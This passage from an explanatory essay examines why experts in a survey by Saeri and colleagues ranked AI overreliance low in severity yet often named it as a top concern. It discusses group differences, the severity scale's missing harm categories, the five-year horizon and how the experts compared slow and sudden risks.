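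On Weber's account, people who calculate carefully should rate a slow harm as serious yet feel little concern about it. These experts did the opposite, placing overreliance much higher when they said what concerned them than when they estimated its severity. Perhaps many of them had seen people around them come to depend on AI, which gave them the experience that gradual hazards usually don't provide. That explanation is speculative, and choosing a risk as a top concern is not the same as being afraid of it.

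The two rankings may differ for more ordinary reasons. They came from different groups, because only the 111 experts who claimed expertise in overreliance could rate its severity, while everyone could name it as a concern. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside people's own fields may have stood out more to them, or that experts cared about things the severity scale did not measure. Comparing how often those 111 experts and the others chose overreliance as a top concern would help separate these explanations, and the data are public.

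The scale may well have missed some kinds of harm. It defined each level of harm in ten areas, including physical injury, financial loss, civil rights, democratic norms and privacy, but none covered loneliness, lost skill or emotional dependence. An expert who expected millions of people to become lonelier had no obvious way to record this as severe harm without also predicting damage in a listed area, such as deaths or financial losses. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have found the thresholds easier to picture for security threats than for gradual social change.

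The five-year limit also favours sudden dangers. If the yearly harm from some form of dependence rose steadily from zero over 30 years, the first five years would contain only (5/30)², or about 3%, of the total. The harm from a cyberattack in the third year would count in full. The limit may have lowered both rankings for overreliance, but it cannot explain the difference between them, because it applied to both.

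The experts also considered some slow harms serious. They ranked the concentration of power fourth by severity, with an average of 3.47 out of 5, just below the 3.49 for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. It was also their second most common top concern, chosen by 23.5%, after weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. Another 21.6% chose the loss of a shared sense of reality, which could also build up over years. Weakened thinking came under a separate heading, loss of human agency, so the result for overreliance does not cover it.

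Overreliance ranked twentieth, but the experts on average still gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, even if governments and companies took sensible, affordable precautions. These probabilities may be too high, because people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting.

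The ranking nevertheless weakens the comparison with climate change. Weber began with a gradual hazard that alarmed scientists but not the public. The specialists best placed to judge overreliance on AI rated it less severe, on average, than 19 other risks. Someone who worries more about a cyberattack than about depending on a chatbot may rank those risks as many experts do, so a lack of urgency about overreliance does not need a psychological explanation.
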